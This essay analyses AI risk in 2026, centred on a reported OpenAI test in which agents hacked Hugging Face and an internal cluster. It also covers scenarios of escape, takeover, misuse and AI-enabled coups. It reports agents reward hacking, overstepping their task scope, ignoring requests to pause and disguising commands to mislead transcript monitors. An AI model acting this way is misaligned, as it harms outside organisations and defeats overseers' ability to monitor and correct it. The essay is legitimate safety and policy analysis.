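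Agents also produce more work than people can read, which is a daily problem for a company that speeds up by running more of them. To investigate the July attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. One person reading a transcript an hour, an optimistic pace given their length, would need 32 working weeks. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

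Developers have less evidence about whether their safety methods work on their most advanced model than on earlier ones. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano said that nobody has yet shown that two common methods work on advanced systems: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. A monitor that catches all cheating by this year's model may miss cheating by next year's. If capability rises in small steps, developers can find such failures while the stakes are still modest. They have to rely more on guesswork when capability rises sharply between tests.

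Slower progress does not always help, though. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so there was little to study. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (work to make models pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible because researchers can now observe the failures directly, but nobody knows how much risk a year of such work would remove.

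### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than the models its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

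*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents communicated through an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data and credentials. Some of the same agents, or others, then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says its products and customer data were not affected.

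The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and his colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them no points. A company therefore cannot prevent such behaviour just by securing its scorer, because agents may act on mistaken beliefs about it.

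OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over goals from one another. There is good evidence that seemingly impossible tasks played a role. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. We would expect this from the calculation above, although that calculation concerns training and the attack happened during a test.

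The agents' cooperation surprised many observers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the group information. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. One stopped because, according to its reasoning text, the task did not cover harm to real outside systems, and another agent replied with a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also mentions an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join.

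OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July about other suspicious activity led staff to discover the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in. This delay is at least as good evidence as the attack itself for the premise that safeguards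 are not keeping up.

OpenAI chose the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The explanation of how training produced the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text. One reader of the report wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

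The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised a command as a different one. All the disguises they saw were small in scale. But safety monitors that read such transcripts need them to be accurate, and the agents had put a good deal of research into falsifying them.

### Other incidents in 2026

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Veiga names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The scale was much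 smaller than in OpenAI's case, but a second company with its own models and training methods had a similar failure, so the problem was probably not unique to OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. That is about 16% of runs if none had more than one. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because testers choose situations in which a model might misbehave. But it does suggest that a company need not launch tens of thousands of agents before one oversteps its task. Antena 3 reports that Christiano cited a test by the institute in which a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package.

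OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within its scope. This is evidence on both sides, since the problem had persisted through two months of intense attention, but the company found the fault in Astra before releasing it.

Some incidents don't involve hacking. *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (The Indian Express, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a homicide.

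### Poor security or a dangerous tendency

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, published by the Breakthrough Institute, gives a much less alarming account of the July attack. Its two authors, who describe themselves as supporters of technological progress without special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned their tactics in training, which rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a badly secured test environment and switched off its standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find out where it fails.

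Most of this is correct, and OpenAI's own account supports it, but it is a weaker argument against the danger than it appears. People who worry about misalignment expect this kind of behaviour to come from training, and it can do damage whether or not the model has a will. Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack but left the tendency in place for the next model, which might be better at escaping. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly prosaic.

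The essay also argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. That matters a great deal for the public, who use those models, but a company that speeds up its research with AI relies on internal models, and an internal model was mainly responsible for the July break-ins. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, also took part, but with reduced safeguards. It reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private test data to a public page. The essay's evidence therefore supports keeping safeguards on during internal work more than it supports dismissing the risk.

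### From an incident to a catastrophe

The July agents caused little economic damage. A similar group would have to complete several more steps to cause harm on a global scale.

1. It would have to keep going for a long time after its developer discovered it.
2. It would need computing power, money or accounts that the developer could not take away.
3. It would have to withstand determined efforts to shut it down.
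4. It would need to harm people outside computer networks, or disrupt the systems they depend on badly enough to kill many of them.

The agents made some progress on persistence. They rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and one gained a foothold on another company's cloud platform from which agents could launch further attacks. However, they still ran on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI could stop them. A frontier model needs specialised hardware, so an escaped copy could not simply move to ordinary home computers. Malicious programs it had left on such computers could keep running, but without the model's ability to plan.

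The agents relied almost entirely on resources OpenAI had given them. They pooled the computing power of separate test runs and found credentials to other people's accounts, which a company can cancel once it knows about them. But they showed that a group of agents can gather far more resources than any one of them was supposed to have.

There is less evidence that agents resist shutdown. The agents in this incident tried to deceive a scorer, and their operators found out late mainly because of poor communication and weak monitoring. In Christiano's view, the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those differences are large because an agent that hides its work to pass a test may stop once the test is over, while one that fights its operators has a reason to continue.

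As for harm beyond computers, none of the 2026 break-ins came close to causing mass deaths. But the four steps are not independent, because a model that becomes much better at planning and hacking would probably improve at the first three together. We therefore can't multiply four small probabilities and conclude that the danger is negligible.

#### Why a narrow goal might lead to a wide conflict

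A program trained to pass tests might try to control much more than the tests. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the usual explanation. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score is to control the grader. The company would undo that if it found out, so a capable system has a reason to hide what it has done or to control the company too. Outsiders could then intervene, which gives the system a reason to extend its control further. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can require the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

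Christiano's scenario follows this path. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI* describes how a system might first take over one company, then spread through the internet, enter other organisations and win people to its side. The system would benefit if the tools people rely on were compromised and fewer people were watching. The lectures discuss hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons as possible advantages for AI, and explain why shutting it down might be harder than it seems. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of such a takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months, but stresses that his estimates are not based on a quantitative model.

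Mowshowitz accepts the danger but lists several ways the process could stop. The system might stop seeking control once it had its score, or it might judge the risks of a conflict too high. People might also notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to repair. The July attack gives some reason to doubt the first possibility. Many agents had held the correct flag for days and still kept going, because they treated it as insufficient in their reasoning text. A system that is never certain of its score may have no natural stopping point.

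Whether people would notice in time is harder to settle. In a debate with Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman argues that AI can do bad things without causing extinction, and that each failure gives people a chance to stop. Shapira replies that he sees nobody at the AI companies with a button that would stop everything. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their plans after relatively harmless incidents, which supports Korman's view. But his view assumes that failures get worse gradually. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. If models improve twice as fast, they advance further between incidents, so the next warning may come too late.

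#### How soon

Amodei's forecast is the most specific. He describes a swarm, more capable than OpenAI's but just as misaligned, that takes over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his September essay, he put this six to 12 months away, between March and September 2027. He calls it "my worry" and bases it on the growing speed of AI progress. He does not calculate how a botnet would spread or how defenders would respond.

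The forecast is fairly plausible in claiming that a similar failure could do far more damage within a year, since the July agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems and models are improving quickly. Its claim about a takeover of the entire internet is much bolder. In July, 700 agents using OpenAI's chips reached parts of a few organisations' systems, while the internet consists of many networks with different software and different defenders, some of whom will also use AI. The forecast also assumes that misalignment stays about as bad as it was and that somebody again runs such a swarm without adequate safeguards. The second assumption may hold even if one company changes its practices, because OpenAI itself expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

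Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is less worried about the present. In Dublin in October, he said that the incidents have not been very serious because today's systems "aren't that powerful yet". But he added that they could become major in 2027 or the following couple of years if companies and governments did not do more to secure their systems. His view counts against claims that a catastrophe could happen now, but it is largely compatible with Amodei's. Both expect the danger to grow soon, and Amodei also thinks that catastrophic damage would require a more capable swarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees more sharply. According to Antena 3, he accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and other serious risks but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

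The evidence for loss of control is strongest for the early steps toward catastrophe. Models do break rules in pursuit of a score, they can cooperate while doing so, and a leading company failed to notice this for days. So far, the later steps, in which models keep resisting people and turn a break-in into mass deaths, are supported mostly by argument.

### When AI does the safety research

AI also speeds up safety work. Wijk and colleagues could analyse the July transcripts in weeks only because agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI used AI monitors to search its models' reasoning for misbehaviour it had missed. Anthropic has used Claude agents as automated alignment researchers to develop and test alignment methods.

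How much this reduces the risk depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capability does. Suppose capability advances 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic. If safety research also becomes 1.9 times as productive, the company still does the same amount of safety work for each gain in capability. If it becomes only 1.3 times as productive, the company does about a third less. If it becomes three times as productive, the company does nearly 60% more, and rapid development could make the next model safer than slow development would have.

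Safety research may lag. AI is well suited to experiments with a clear measure of success, but nobody has a reliable way to score whether a model would behave well in a situation that no tester has thought of. An automated researcher may also hack its reward, for example by finding a method that scores well but fails in practice. A false result in safety research could be worse than no result, because a company might rely on it when deciding to go ahead. People therefore have to check the work, and there are too few reviewers.

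A company can offset some of this by assigning a larger share of its agents and chips to safety work. The share Anthropic assigns would be useful evidence, but METR's planned check of it never took place.

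## Attacks and weapons made with a company's models

Even some people who doubt the other routes to catastrophe worry about misuse, because a model that never goes beyond its instructions can still do great harm if a criminal writes them. The Breakthrough Journal essay plays down misalignment but accepts that governments, criminals and other groups could do terrible damage with AI. It says the new risks will probably look much like the old ones.

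### The defenders' window

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. The defenders' window is the time between defenders getting a new capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. It closes when a company releases the model without effective safeguards, somebody steals it, or an open model catches up. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that gives a new model only to trusted defenders can offer them a window of about that length, unless a rival releases an equivalent sooner.

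A company's speed can matter even if the window stays the same length. Suppose that each new model reveals a batch of flaws that takes defenders three months to fix, and that an open model can find the same flaws four months after the new model appears. With a new model every six months, defenders finish each batch with a month to spare. With a new model every two months, the work piles up:

| Batch of flaws | New model appears | Defenders finish | Open model catches up | Time exposed |
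|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 4 | None |
| Second | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Third | Month 4 | Month 9 | Month 8 | 1 month |
| Sixth | Month 10 | Month 18 | Month 14 | 4 months |

Defenders would keep up if the new models also let them fix a batch in two months. Slowing one company would not help defenders much unless its rivals slowed too.

Rai reports that in August 2026, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning that there might be only months left to strengthen cybersecurity. The letter singled out hospitals and public institutions, many of which run outdated software.

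### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over a whole network. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

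AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes by luck alone about 18% of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation because the newer version also completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

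In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If open models are four months behind in hacking, as they are in general, then at the February rate they could complete tasks a little over half as long as the leading model could. An attacker who waited for the open model would therefore lose fairly little capability.

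The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, the tests may understate what attackers could do, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and results were still improving at the limit. Newer models have overtaken both versions.

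### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Well-defended systems are the subject of the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical":

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
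- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High", the level below. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was judging its own model, and breaking into a product under test is easier than breaking into an organisation whose staff are actively defending it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI threatens only neglected systems.

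Two days later OpenAI released Astra widely, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. It limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later. Anthropic had gone further in April by restricting a whole model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

Restricting functions works only if the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only barrier and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

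1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also uses automatic filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. These safeguards could also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A company's safeguards, even if perfect, would cover only its own models. They give defenders time, but attackers can eventually switch to an open model and remove its safeguards.

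### Attacks so far

Attackers already use AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or plausibly may have. It records 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases and only assisted a person in 197. The database counts published reports, so it must miss many attacks, and part of the rise may reflect greater attention to AI.

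In November, Google reported the first attack system it had seen that finds and exploits flaws without human intervention. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system studied software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked those flaws. Some of its models ran locally, so an AI company could not stop them by blocking a user's account.

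The FBI has warned about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security that criminals have used since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider that compromised three servers in 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

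Attackers who use AI still rely mostly on old methods. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals still depend on stolen passwords and systems that nobody has updated, and that the new tools are easier to spot because they leave traces. That favours defenders for now, though researchers expect the tools to improve.

### Whether defenders gain more

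Defenders also get better tools, and Project Glasswing offers some evidence of how much they help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations together recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

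The model's abilities may only partly explain these findings. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and a search on that scale with older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined.

Epoch AI found clearer progress in turning known flaws into working attacks, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Such a jump makes the danger arrive sooner. But if only one company makes the jump and it restricts access to the model, defenders may also get more time than usual to prepare, because open models will take longer to catch up.

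After defenders find a flaw, the software's maker has to repair it and every customer has to install the repair. A large technology company may install it within days, while a hospital with old equipment may take months or never do it. Systems like the one Google found exploit that delay, since each published repair helps attackers work out how to target computers that still lack it. Defenders as a whole could therefore gain more than attackers even as the slowest defenders become less safe.

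### The novice laboratory trial

A pandemic could cause mass deaths more directly than a computer attack could. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). This result did not show whether o3 could help a beginner with physical laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

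Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Chance could easily produce this difference. In an analysis designed after the results were in, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. Participants with AI did get further through most procedures.

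The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks due to AI. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI could help anyone get them.

### Newer evidence on biology

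Today's models are much better, but two of the researchers' explanations for the small effect have different implications for how much that would help beginners. Improved written advice would help only a little if beginners mainly lacked practical skill, but better models could help a lot if the advice was wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Of the 56 people with AI who appeared to have passed the computer-based planning step of one task, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The other plans were often unworkable because the models had given bad advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate beginners' ability, because those who planned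 well were perhaps also more careful workers. However, the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, which makes the original trial a poor guide to current risk.

AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 found gains of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

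*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which the company Reflection gave novices five hours with either its Beam model or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. The trial adds little evidence, because the group was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

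Reflection wanted the trial to show how much risk Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already posed. But if every developer judges releases this way, comparing its model with the most capable one already available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

Anthropic sets its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card (a technical document on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Like OpenAI's cyber designation, these are a company's judgements of its own product, but the first is more credible because the company was admitting a danger.

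### Skill and materials

Many experts answer that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon. An attacker also needs advanced knowledge, special equipment and materials that are hard to get, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports. The trial supports this objection, which is a strong one against the idea that a chatbot can turn anybody into a bioterrorist.

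It is weaker against people who already have a laboratory. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies the expertise such people already have, according to Digi24's summary. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got round Claude's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. The researchers' intentions are unclear because legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

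Some biosecurity researchers think lack of skill is an overrated obstacle, even for beginners. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Only a handful of beginners completed the trial's core tasks, with or without AI, so those skills are not easy to learn in eight weeks, though a determined person could spend longer learning them.

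Controls on materials can still work if people who want to do harm get access to AI. For example, the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Such controls matter more in biology because the defenders' window is less useful there. Four months may be enough time to repair a browser but far too little to prepare for a new disease. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine must first be developed, tested and manufactured.

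### Which harms could be global

The recorded computer attacks are evidence of costly harm. In India, for instance, AI-assisted attacks led to unauthorised payments at financial companies (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Thousands of such thefts could be ruinous without causing mass deaths or bringing down a government.

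Attacks on power, water or hospitals come closer to catastrophe. Switzerland confirmed that four attacks with AI agents had succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). But an attacker can break into an operator's computers without stopping its services, and global harm would require long failures in many places at once. Astra's designation is more relevant to this danger than thefts are, because it concerns well-protected critical systems. It shows an ability to break into those systems, but not to keep services down while engineers repair them.

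Estimates often combine the two kinds of harm. Rai describes a survey of 272 experts that put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years, even with practical precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so the 12% is not the chance of mass deaths alone.

A single successful biological attack could cause harm worldwide, so even a modest increase in an attacker's chances matters. However, the best experiment tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old. A laboratory trial of trained biologists using current models would provide much better evidence about the danger, but nobody appears to have published one.

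## Secret progress and power in the hands of one company

A third route to catastrophe is that the people who run an AI company could misuse its models, and they have access to stronger versions than outside criminals usually do. Forethought lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from misaligned AI. Better alignment would not remove this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would obey someone who wanted to overthrow a government.

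### Models that only the company can use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how the model a company uses internally may differ from the public version. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies even with dangerous requests. The model may also have permission to read and change the company's code or start training runs.

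Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back their best models for longer in future, because AI that does the work of scarce researchers may be worth more to a company when used internally than when sold. Companies have not consistently done this so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a company that keeps buying chips has a reason to release its models because it needs paying customers.

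When AI progress speeds up, the same delay in releasing models hides more of it from the public. If a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it, outsiders see what the company could do six months earlier. At 1.9 times the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company would make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in more than eleven.

Outsiders can also watch for new data centres and large chip orders. But an acceleration that came entirely from better software would need neither, so Stix and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company without any visible warning. Whether that is possible depends on whether automated research would run short of chips, which is unsettled. If it did, the company would have to buy more, and its suppliers would notice. Employees can also raise the alarm, but there would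 be fewer of them once AI had taken over most of their work. Outside assessments help, but much of the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic was redacted when it was published.

### Apollo's two scenarios

In Apollo's first scenario, a company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers trust it with bigger projects and more computing power. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments over its objectives slow it down. The developers reward results, and the system can get them by working around rules, so it learns to gather resources, evade oversight and protect its goal from changes. Because it also helps build its successors, it can weaken the monitoring software, hide copies of itself or sabotage safety research that might expose it. By the time anyone notices, it may be running in thousands of places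 across the company and its partners.

The July attack somewhat supports the early part of this story. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The later part requires a system that pursues a hidden goal across generations of models, and nobody has reported finding one.

In the second scenario, the systems stay under control but the company gains power. Its AI workforce can outcompete human businesses, works too fast for regulators to follow and never goes on strike. Governments come to rely on the company's AI for intelligence and strategic advice, and power shifts to the company without anybody planning it. Alternatively, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model, begin with legitimate work and drift into using it for their own ends. This might take very few people,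 whereas an ordinary corporate conspiracy needs accomplices and leaves a paper trail.

Apollo's report includes a rough calculation of how fast such a company might move. It assumes that better algorithms now cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year, a threefold gain in efficiency, and that AI raises the gain to ninefold. The time t needed for a threefold gain is then

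9^t = 3, so t = 0.5 years

The company therefore does a year's work in six months. This doubles the rate of progress, rather than tripling it as Stix and colleagues say, because the gains compound. METR later estimated a similar speedup for Anthropic on a different measure. Doubling the rate of progress would not by itself let a company overpower its rivals or its government.

### What the law requires

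*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how four sets of enacted or proposed rules treated internal use of AI as of January 2026.

| Law or bill | Treatment of internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covers it, because the Act includes systems that a company puts into service "for own use" | A general description of safety procedures and reports of serious incidents, but detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
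| California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from it | Confidential summaries each quarter and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Has nearly the same requirement, for models with a link to New York | Confidential summaries each quarter, incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bans non-compliant models only if they leave the developer's custody | Code, training data and model weights, if regulators ask for them |

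The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively." This is one gap, because a model can go from an experiment to a tool that everybody there relies on without passing any point that clearly counts as deployment.

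The rules also suit finished products better than systems that keep changing. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to other systems. By March the model may be much more capable. If the company judged every change too small to report, regulators would hear nothing until the next quarterly summary.

Regulators also get nearly all their information from the company. The state laws require only summaries of test results and give nobody the job of checking them. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. California protects employees who assess critical safety risks and report their concerns, but New York's act has no such provision.

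Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem in the federal bill. Regulators could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the company had a system worth investigating. The problem is smaller for Anthropic and OpenAI, since regulators already know they exist, but regulators may still not know which unreleased models to ask about.

### The argument about coups

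Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. They consider company executives, heads of state and military officials. The AI they have in mind surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers now need, and could obey a single person.
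2. A developer could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person or a small group.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to much stronger AI than anybody else has.

Some routes to a coup need only one of these, so an objection to one premise does not defeat the whole argument.

#### Replacing the people rulers need

Even dictators depend on others. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup and officials can resign, as the US attorney general did in 1973 when President Nixon told him to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Large projects also need many willing people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with an AI workforce would need to persuade far fewer people. AI could also help a leader carry out a coup without having been designed to. For example, a government might buy military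 robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a company's lack of an armed force may not prevent it from staging a coup, because a coup may need very little force. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A company can replace its engineers with AI, but only the government can replace its soldiers. Even so, a company might hack military systems, supply the AI that runs them, or secretly build drones in automated factories.

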